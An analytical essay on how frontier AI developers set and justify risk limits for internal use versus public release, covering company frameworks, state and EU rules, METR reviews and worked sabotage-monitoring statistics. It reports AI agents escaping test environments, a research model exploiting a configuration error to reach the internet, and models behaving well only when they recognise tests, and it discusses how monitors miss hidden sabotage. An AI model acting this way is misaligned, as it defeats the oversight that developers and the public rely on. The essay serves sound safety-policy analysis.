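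OpenAI has since described a more uniform procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, it runs more safety tests, studies the alerts from internal use, and has outsiders test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

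OpenAI may move its first check even earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". Developers would then have to justify some of the risk before employees start using the model.

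Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model the public can use, but not every internal model. They must cover an internal model if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed those posed by models covered by a prior Risk Report". At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The comparison is with models that earlier reports covered, not with the most recent internal model, so the company could not avoid the rule indefinitely through a series of small upgrades.

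But Anthropic would not have to report on an internal model that was much better at designing biological weapons and no better at research or deception. This makes sense if Anthropic thinks its employees are very unlikely to misuse the model, but the public would not learn about a capability that a thief or malicious insider could exploit. The rule also covers only what Anthropic must publish, not whether it may use a model. Anthropic reviews models before internal use, but it can publish its analysis after that use begins.

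Google DeepMind originally reviewed safety cases before external launches. In 2025, it extended this practice to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Meta counts internal use as a kind of deployment and assesses the remaining risk before deploying a model, which implies that employees should not get a model before this assessment. Meta publishes a report on each frontier model release, but for internal use it gives the relevant authorities a summary of its assessments "as appropriate".

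| Company | Does it state a maximum probability? | Does the standard apply before internal use? | Does it differ from the standard for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No. It recommends "a strong argument" | Anthropic reviews models first, but may publish its analysis later | Yes. Weapons standards focus on products and theft, and sabotage standards mainly on internal use |
| OpenAI | No. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Yes, but the requirements depend on the capability | Yes. At the High level, misuse safeguards are for external deployment |
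| Google DeepMind | No. Risk must be acceptable | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could accelerate AI research | Yes. Reviews before release cover more kinds of danger |
| Meta | No. Its thresholds depend on how much a model contributes to a threat | By implication, since internal deployment counts as deployment | The risk test is similar, but reporting on internal use is less public |

Written rules do not show what companies do in practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests had finished before broad internal deployment. One answer was that all external tests for scheming, cyberattacks and awareness of being tested had finished before then, and another was that external tests finished only afterwards. In the second case, the company might have run thorough tests of its own, but nobody independent had confirmed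 the results when broad internal deployment began.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

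The study assessed companies' documents, not their conduct, so a cautious company with a vague framework would score badly, while a reckless one could raise its score by publishing a precise limit it had no way to check. The criteria also assume that practices from other industries suit AI, which some developers would dispute while risk estimates remain so unreliable. Still, the low scores on tolerance are hard to dismiss as strict marking, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept within its tolerance if they do not know what it is.

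Since then, the companies have improved their reporting more than their definitions of how much risk they will accept. Anthropic now has to discuss absolute risk and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models pose similar ones. OpenAI describes separate reviews for internal use and release, and Meta has committed to assessing internal use regularly. These changes would probably earn the companies higher marks for analysing and governing risk. But the terms "a strong argument" and "acceptable levels" leave the maximum acceptable probability of harm as unclear as it was in 2025.

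### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

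The law makes much less information public about internal use than about release. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public does not normally see these summaries.

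SB 53 defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but sets no limit on its probability. Each developer writes its own standard, and the state can fine it for breaking that standard. This gives companies a reason to be vague. For example, a leaked estimate of a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of catastrophe could be evidence of a violation if the developer had promised to stay below 1 in 10,000, but it would prove little if the developer had promised only to keep the risk "acceptable".

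How California enforces the law could change this. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how the state implements it to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. EconoTimes reported that California also sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards. Such an order could impose an outside standard on internal work, though it would be more likely to specify security measures than a probability.

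New York came closer to setting its own level of acceptable risk. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable, so the company would not have had the final say, even though the standard was not a number. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on developers' own frameworks, including for internal use, and on faster incident reporting.

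The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to defining measurable levels of risk, explaining which they consider acceptable, and adding a safety margin. They should continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Code is stricter than SB 53 because it makes a company's decision depend on its own criteria. But the company still chooses the criteria, and they can be capability thresholds instead of probabilities. Meta has declined to sign the Code.

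The Code covers a model's internal use mainly when that model also reaches the European market. The AI Act generally applies to models that a company sells or otherwise supplies there, so a model that never leaves its developer may fall outside it. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 could be one such model. A developer might therefore face fewer European obligations for keeping its most dangerous model internal than for releasing it with strong safeguards.

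OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is intended to satisfy both the Californian law and the European Code, but OpenAI publishes no numerical limit in it. OpenAI may approve a model for internal use if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", and the framework uses the same phrase for deployment. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that they will get around oversight. Theft by an employee, for instance, would fall under the company's security rules.

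### What release decisions reveal

Because the written standards are vague, a company's decisions might be a better guide to how much risk it accepts. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a company using a model that it would not release to everyone. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on February 24, 2026. According to the system card (the technical report that accompanied the model), the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review beforehand, which it had not done for earlier models.

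On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it had been using internally, and gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The partners included large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because attackers could have used it for hacking. Anthropic hoped to release models of similar ability once it had developed better safeguards.

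Anthropic's decisions about internal use and public release concerned different dangers. A one-day review was enough for staff to start using the model, but six weeks later the company still considered it too dangerous for the public. The review looked for signs of misalignment, while the main reason for withholding the model was the risk of misuse by outsiders. Anthropic could reasonably have thought that a few thousand employees were much less likely than the public to use the model for crime.

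Anthropic withheld the model even though, according to the system card, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. Someone who relied on the policy alone would therefore have overestimated the risk that the company was willing to accept from a public release.

#### The debate about keeping models internal

Mills reports that by November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some were considering whether future models should ever reach the public. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

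One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders some of the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. A customer might receive a proof or a drug design but could not instruct the model that produced it. This would greatly reduce misuse by outsiders because the company would decide which questions the model answered.

It would do much less about misalignment. Mills's sources described advanced models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. If that is the main reason not to release them, it is also a reason to worry about using them internally, where they might reach the company's code and computing clusters. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models, and added that Anthropic had delayed the early training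 of a recent model to improve security.

Supporters of internal use could reply that a company can monitor its own use more closely than its customers' use. That may make internal use safer, but the company would have to show this for each model. People who want to stop training reject this reply, or at least doubt that anyone can show in time that internal use is safer. They may have the same risk tolerance as their colleagues but expect monitoring to fail more often.

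#### Why withholding a model does not prove a double standard

A company that uses a model internally but withholds it from the public does not necessarily tolerate more risk from internal use. If the company keeps to its limits, it estimates that the probability of a given catastrophe from internal use is no higher than the maximum it accepts for internal use. If it withholds the model because the risk is too high, it estimates that the probability of the same catastrophe from public release is above the maximum it accepts for release. Both can be true when the two maximums are equal, because the company may estimate that release is riskier.

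Suppose three companies with different risk tolerances each estimate the yearly risk at 1 in 50,000 from internal use and 1 in 1,000 from public release. All three would make the same decision.

| Company's tolerance | Internal limit | Public limit | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Stricter internally | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Use internally, withhold from public |
| The same | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Use internally, withhold from public |
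| Looser internally | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Use internally, withhold from public |

A company's decision to use a model internally but not release it proves that the company tolerates more risk from internal use only if the estimated risk from internal use is at least as high as the risk from release. If r is the estimated risk, T is the highest risk the company tolerates, and r_internal ≥ r_public, then T_internal ≥ r_internal ≥ r_public > T_public. For example, a company that used a model internally at a risk of 1 in 500, but refused to release it at a risk of 1 in 1,000, would be tolerating more than twice as much risk from internal use.

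Even this assumes that the company withheld the model because of the risk. The company might instead lack the computing power to serve millions of customers, or want to keep an advantage over its competitors. In that case, the risk from release could be well within its limit, and the decision would not be evidence about T_public. A company that withholds a model for commercial reasons may prefer to cite safety, so its public explanation is not always enough to establish its reason.

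Decisions to delay internal use suggest that companies' tolerance for internal risk has some upper limit. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic has postponed full internal use of one model. If a company published its risk estimates before and after such a delay, outsiders could narrow down its limit. For example, if it stopped at an estimated risk of 1 in 2,000 and resumed at 1 in 20,000, its limit would probably be between the two.

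The inference also works only if the company applies its limit consistently. Managers might approve internal use early because the research team is impatient, then examine a release carefully because customers and journalists will notice a mistake. They would be accepting more risk internally without having decided to. To outsiders, this would look the same as a deliberate choice or a belief that internal use was safer.

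#### What disclosure would settle the question

To find out which explanation is right, outsiders would need the company's risk estimates for internal use and public release. The estimates would have to cover the same model, severity of harm and period, include the effect of safeguards, and leave out possession risk. Both would also have to be the same type of estimate, either best estimates or upper bounds.

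If a company withheld a model for safety but used it internally, and its risk estimate was higher for internal use than for release, it must accept more risk from internal use. Its reasons would then matter. It might cite safety research that only internal use could provide, or it might have given the question little thought. If the internal estimate were lower, outsiders would also need to know the company's risk limits, because any of the three companies in the table could have made the same decision.

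A company that has already started using a model has an incentive to produce an internal estimate that justifies the decision. Its estimates would be more convincing if it recorded them and its limits before each decision, along with cases in which it refused or delayed internal use. Anthropic already has to discuss in its Risk Reports whether decisions to start using certain internal models between reports still appear reasonable. Including the original estimates would make that discussion much more informative.

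A company might not want to publish some of the details because they could help attackers, but an outside assessor could check them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent assessors employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. They would continuously examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned its models are. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. These assessors could report whether the estimated risk from internal use was higher or lower than the estimated risk from release, without revealing either figure or how the safeguards worked.

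## Writing numerical limits and showing that they are met

Phrases such as "acceptable levels" leave a developer free to decide afterwards how much risk it meant. A numerical limit removes some of that freedom, but only if someone also defines what the developer must measure, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens when the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Showing that a model meets a limit is much harder than writing one.

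### Two sample limits

The invented limits below use the same severity and probability for internal use and public release. Together they would allow one developer a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per year.

| | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | An incident, or linked series of incidents, that kills at least 1,000 people anywhere | The same |
| Highest probability | 1 in 20,000 for each year of use | The same |
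| When harm counts | Up to 10 years after the use that contributed to it | The same |
| Pathways | Insider misuse, harmful action by the model, sabotage of successors, and any extra risk of theft | Outsider misuse, harmful action in customers' systems, and any extra risk of theft |
| Confidence | The average estimate and a 95% upper bound must both be within the limit | The same |
| Action if the risk exceeds the limit | Within 24 hours, stop all use except isolated testing and tell the regulator | Within 24 hours, switch off the dangerous function or the whole service and tell the regulator |
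| Condition for restarting | An independent reviewer confirms that the risk is back within the limit | The same |

The ten-year window is meant to include harm from a sabotaged successor or from a biological weapon that takes years to build. Neither limit covers possession risk, which would need a separate limit. The two limits are also fairly loose, because together they allow a probability ten times ONR's upper target for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, even though they apply to a much larger disaster.

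A developer could not take the required action after releasing downloadable weights. To release them under this limit, it would first have to show that the risk would stay below 1 in 20,000 in every year that people used the copies.

Crossing a threshold does not always have to stop the activity. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it could instead require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run more thorough tests. A developer could add such a warning level at 1 in 40,000.

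### From a limit to measurable triggers

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so Koessler and colleagues recommend working backwards from the risk threshold. The developer builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet model every route to harm from a general-purpose technology, so they expect developers to begin with a few important scenarios.

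To apply this method to the sample limits, the developer first divides each limit among the pathways.

| Pathway | Internal allowance (per 100,000 years) | Public allowance (per 100,000 years) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful action by the model | 1 | 1 |
| Sabotage of a successor | 2 | 0 |
| Extra risk of theft | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pathways that nobody has listed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **5** | **5** |

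The allowance for unlisted pathways is a guess, but leaving it out would imply that the list was complete.

For sabotage, the developer might multiply three probabilities: that the model attempts serious sabotage during the year, that the attempt gets past the safeguards, and that undetected sabotage eventually causes a catastrophe. Suppose assessors estimate the first at 1 in 100 and the third at 1 in 20. To keep the risk within a limit of 2 in 100,000, the safeguards may then miss at most 4% of attempts, because 1/100 × 4/100 × 1/20 = 2/100,000.

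The developer can measure the miss rate by telling the model to hide a harmful change in ordinary code, then counting how often the monitors and human reviewers fail to notice it. If the tests can't show that the miss rate is below 4%, the model loses its access to training code. A capability trigger could exempt weaker models from this requirement. For instance, the developer might need the full monitoring only once a model could write a working hidden change in more than 1 in 10 attempts with the monitors switched off.

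The miss rate has to include attempts in work that nobody monitors. If monitors cover only 90% of the work and catch 96% of the attempts in it, they catch about 86% of attempts overall and miss about 14%, more than three times the allowance. OpenAI's monitoring had this kind of gap before the Hugging Face incident.

For misuse by outsiders, suppose ten users a year try to kill many people with the public model, and each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if the model had no safeguards. To stay within the allowance of 3 in 100,000, the safeguards must let no more than 0.3% of these users get the help they need. Testers would have to imitate a determined attacker's full series of requests, because if each request had a 0.3% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 independent requests would get at least one through about 26% of the time.

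Tests cannot supply every number in these calculations. The developer still has to judge how often a model would attempt sabotage without being told to, or how many users want to kill people. If the true chance of attempted sabotage were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the safeguards could miss at most 0.4% of attempts to meet the same limit.

### What a clean test record proves

Safeguards can catch every attempt in a series of tests by chance and still have a true miss rate above zero. If they miss each attempt with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n attempts without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

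By this rule, 75 trials without a failure would show that the safeguards miss at most 4% of sabotage attempts, and 1,000 would show that at most 0.3% of attackers get through. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a developer whose safeguards missed one sabotage attempt would need about 119 trials instead of 75 to show the same 4% limit.

Much smaller probabilities are harder to establish by testing. Showing that a limit of 1 in a million per task is met takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If each took an hour, a thousand copies of the model would have to work continuously for about four months. Even that limit would be far too loose for a company whose agents perform 10 million tasks a year, since it would allow an average of ten catastrophes a year. To meet the sample limit of 1 in 20,000 per year, the risk per task would have to be below 1 in 200 billion, which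 would take 600 billion trials to show. Breaking a pathway into steps makes some of the testing feasible, but the developer has to rely on judgment for the other steps.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Three million trials might consist of 1,000 scenarios, each run 3,000 times with small variations. If the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the developer effectively has only 1,000 trials, and the upper bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

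Trials must also resemble real use, and they may fail to do so if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only a tenth of the trials then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound rises to 30/n. If it recognises every test, even 3 million clean trials provide no such evidence. In its August report, Anthropic lists this as a limitation and acknowledges that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes. Testers can hide trials among ordinary tasks or build them from records of real work. But a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises, such as unreviewed access to its successor's training data, could still pass.

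Real use can provide some of the missing evidence. In a review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Public release provided evidence about a danger that is often greatest inside the company, and a developer cannot get this evidence for a model it has not released.

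### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation may rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to include that possibility. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a developer argues that the risk is 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The total is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the developer's figure and twice the sample limit.

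Even if the argument gave a risk of 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If independent checks reduced the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 1 in 91,000. The same problem affected the collider safety bounds, which were only as reliable as the physics behind them.

Experts can make such mistakes even about systems they designed. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons of energy, two and a half times the predicted amount. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb was practically inert, an error that rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed.

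An argument can be flawed and still reach the right conclusion, so P(X|not A) is less than 100%. It is difficult to estimate because assessors have to judge how risky they would think the model was if they had never seen the argument. If they put that risk at 0.1% rather than 1%, the total in the example would fall to about 1 in 91,000.

This is why the sample limits apply to the average estimate as well as a 95% upper bound. Suppose assessors are 95% sure the risk is no more than 1 in 20,000, but think there is a 5% chance it is 1 in 100. The upper bound just meets the limit, but the average exceeds it because the 5% chance alone contributes 1 in 2,000.

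Developers can use several arguments so that one flaw does not ruin the whole case. Anthropic's report supports its claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" with four arguments, about earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the actual training process and its alignment assessment. From each argument alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together the arguments could justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not all depend on the same mistake. For example, if the company's tests could not detect well-hidden misalignment, the evidence from earlier models and from the alignment assessment might both be wrong.

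### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

In October 2026, the outside assessor METR reviewed an argument of this kind, Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their assessment relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

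METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

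A risk can be low according to a best estimate and still exceed a cautious limit. METR did not give a probability, but if it doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, the report alone could hardly establish a tight upper bound on the risk. The agreement may also not last as models improve.

METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with much greater access to the company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. An early warning threshold is much less useful if informed people can't agree whether a model has crossed it.

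In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and criticised the company's use of a staff survey as evidence. By August, the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to measure further improvement, according to a blogger's reading of that month's risk report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). If a model scores 98% on such a test and its successor scores 99%, the developer learns little about how much more of its own research the successor can do.

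METR's better access did not let the public check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

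### A wider safety margin for internal use

Weaker outside evidence can justify a wider safety margin for internal use, even if society tolerates the same risk in both settings. Suppose a developer's average estimate of the risk is 1 in 100,000 per year for each setting. Many outsiders have tested the public product, so assessors think the true risk is at most three times the estimate, with 95% confidence. Only the developer has studied internal use, so assessors allow for a true risk up to ten times the estimate. The upper bounds are then 3 in 100,000 for public release and 10 in 100,000 for internal use. If the limit is 5 in 100,000 for both, only public release meets it.

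The developer could fix this by lowering its average estimate for internal use to 1 in 200,000, or by getting better evidence. If an independent assessor examined the monitoring and reduced the factor of ten to four, internal use would pass without any change to its safeguards. A wider margin therefore gives a company an incentive to allow outside assessment, which a permanently lower limit would not do.

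The margin should depend on the evidence for each pathway, though, rather than on the label "internal". A company may know more about insider misuse than about what millions of customers intend. The margin for a public release should also start wide, and the developer could narrow it as evidence arrives. Internal use should have the wider margin mainly for misalignment and sabotage, where a developer's estimate depends heavily on tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

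Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. If they publish only an overall judgment, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies could get away with hiring friendly assessors. Scientists outside the industry also have different incentives from employees, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress. By this standard, the heavily redacted assessment should narrow the margin somewhat, but less than if other researchers could examine the same evidence.

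### Existing estimates of AI risk

Published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely, and most concern AI as a whole rather than one developer's model. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome specifically through a loss of control over AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording or the difference between the groups changed the answer by at least a factor of two.

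Forecasters who have done unusually well at predicting shorter-term events give lower estimates of catastrophic risk from AI than AI experts do. In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which both groups made forecasts and spent months trying to persuade each other. Their paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median forecaster gave about 2%. The discussion hardly reduced the gap.

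If spread evenly over the 78 years, the risk would be about 1 in 650 per year on the experts' estimate and 1 in 3,700 on the forecasters'. Five developers that each used the full sample limits would create a total risk of about 1 in 2,000 per year, though of a much smaller disaster. The industry would therefore exceed that total if the experts are right, but might not if the forecasters are right, depending on how likely they thought smaller disasters were. An even spread is unrealistic, because the risk will probably change as models improve.

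Another method is to break the risk into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) multiplied the probabilities of six conditions. The first is that people will be able to build sufficiently capable AI, and the last is that the loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe. The result was about 5% by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Reviewers who used the same steps reached answers from far below 0.001% to more than 75%, though laying out the steps showed where they disagreed.

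The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) comes closer to what a limit on public release would need. It asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 experienced forecasters for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3% without further progress in AI and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The latter estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

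In that forecast, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk without safeguards and 0.1 points with them. Even 0.1 points is 20 times the sample public-release limit of 1 in 20,000, although it covers all the world's AI models rather than one developer's. That increase, from 0.3% to 0.4%, is also too small to mean much when the experts disagree. A developer could use the study to argue that safeguards matter a great deal, but not to show that it meets the limit.

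None of these forecasts separates internal use from public release, but Anthropic does compare the two in words. In its August report, it claims that for the kinds of misalignment that it knows about, or that appear only in particular contexts, catastrophic harm from external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage". The comparison does not cover misuse, so it does not show which setting is more dangerous overall.

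### The dispute over numbers

The wide spread of estimates is the main reason to doubt that numerical limits can work. An estimate of 1 in 23,000 suggests a precision that nobody has. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 20,000 might approve a model based on that estimate, although an equally careful assessor could have produced 1 in 2,000. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that the risk is hard to bound with confidence even a few months ahead because AI research might suddenly accelerate.

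Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, since most are too imprecise to confirm or refute. On this view, investigators should first produce much more evidence about how models behave and how well safeguards work. A numerical limit could distract from that work if staff spent their time defending the number.

Developers can reduce false precision by reporting ranges. An assessor who thinks the risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 should publish that range. If the limit applied to the upper bound, greater uncertainty would make it harder for the developer to meet. This makes the decision less arbitrary, but the range may be too wide to be useful. If every capable model had an upper bound of 1 in 100, a limit of 1 in 20,000 would in effect ban them all. Some people would welcome that result because developers would have failed to show that the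 risk was below the limit. Others would object that the models were banned because their risk was poorly understood, even though it might be low.

A limit also gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could choose sabotage tests that its monitors can easily pass, or divide a pathway into so many steps that multiplying their probabilities gives a tiny number. Stating the limit in words would not remove this incentive, because a company can call a risk "low" as easily as it can write 1 in 50,000. The number at least commits the company to a specific claim that others can dispute.

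Outsiders can make the tests harder to game by designing them. They can also check a developer's forecasts of events that happen often enough to count. Before each quarter, for instance, the developer could predict how many times its agents will bypass an access control. If it predicts two and finds 40, nobody should trust its estimate of a much rarer catastrophe unless it has a good explanation for the error. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence for that estimate than such an error would be against it, because a model that rarely breaks small rules might still attempt one large act of sabotage.

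Setting a limit also requires someone to make value judgments that people disagree about, including how many deaths matter, how to weigh them against medical progress, and whether harms such as the loss of political freedom should count. Koessler and colleagues treat these trade-offs as a serious difficulty and consider regulators the most legitimate people to resolve them. But a company that states its limits in words makes the same trade-offs less openly. If it approves a model with a 1 in 5,000 risk, it has set a value on the possible deaths, whether or not it publishes the figure.

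Verbal standards can work if each phrase has a fixed meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. In American intelligence reports, the same phrase means 5% to 20%. The panel's lowest category covers 0% to 1%, so a 1 in 200 risk of catastrophe would get the same label as a 1 in 2 million risk. AI developers would need a scale with much finer divisions at the bottom.

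Anthropic's reports show why verbal risk ratings need numerical ranges. Between February and August, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". From those words alone, a reader cannot tell whether the company thinks the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. If "very low" meant 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 per year and "low" meant 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the change would be much clearer, and the company would not have to claim to know the exact figure.

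For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. This is a reasonable way to use uncertain numbers, but it lets a company proceed even when its risk estimate exceeds the threshold. For the sample limits, the regulator could decide on exceptions instead of the developer. If the upper bound exceeded 1 in 20,000, the developer would have to stop unless the regulator agreed in writing, before the work continued, that there was a good reason to accept the higher risk.
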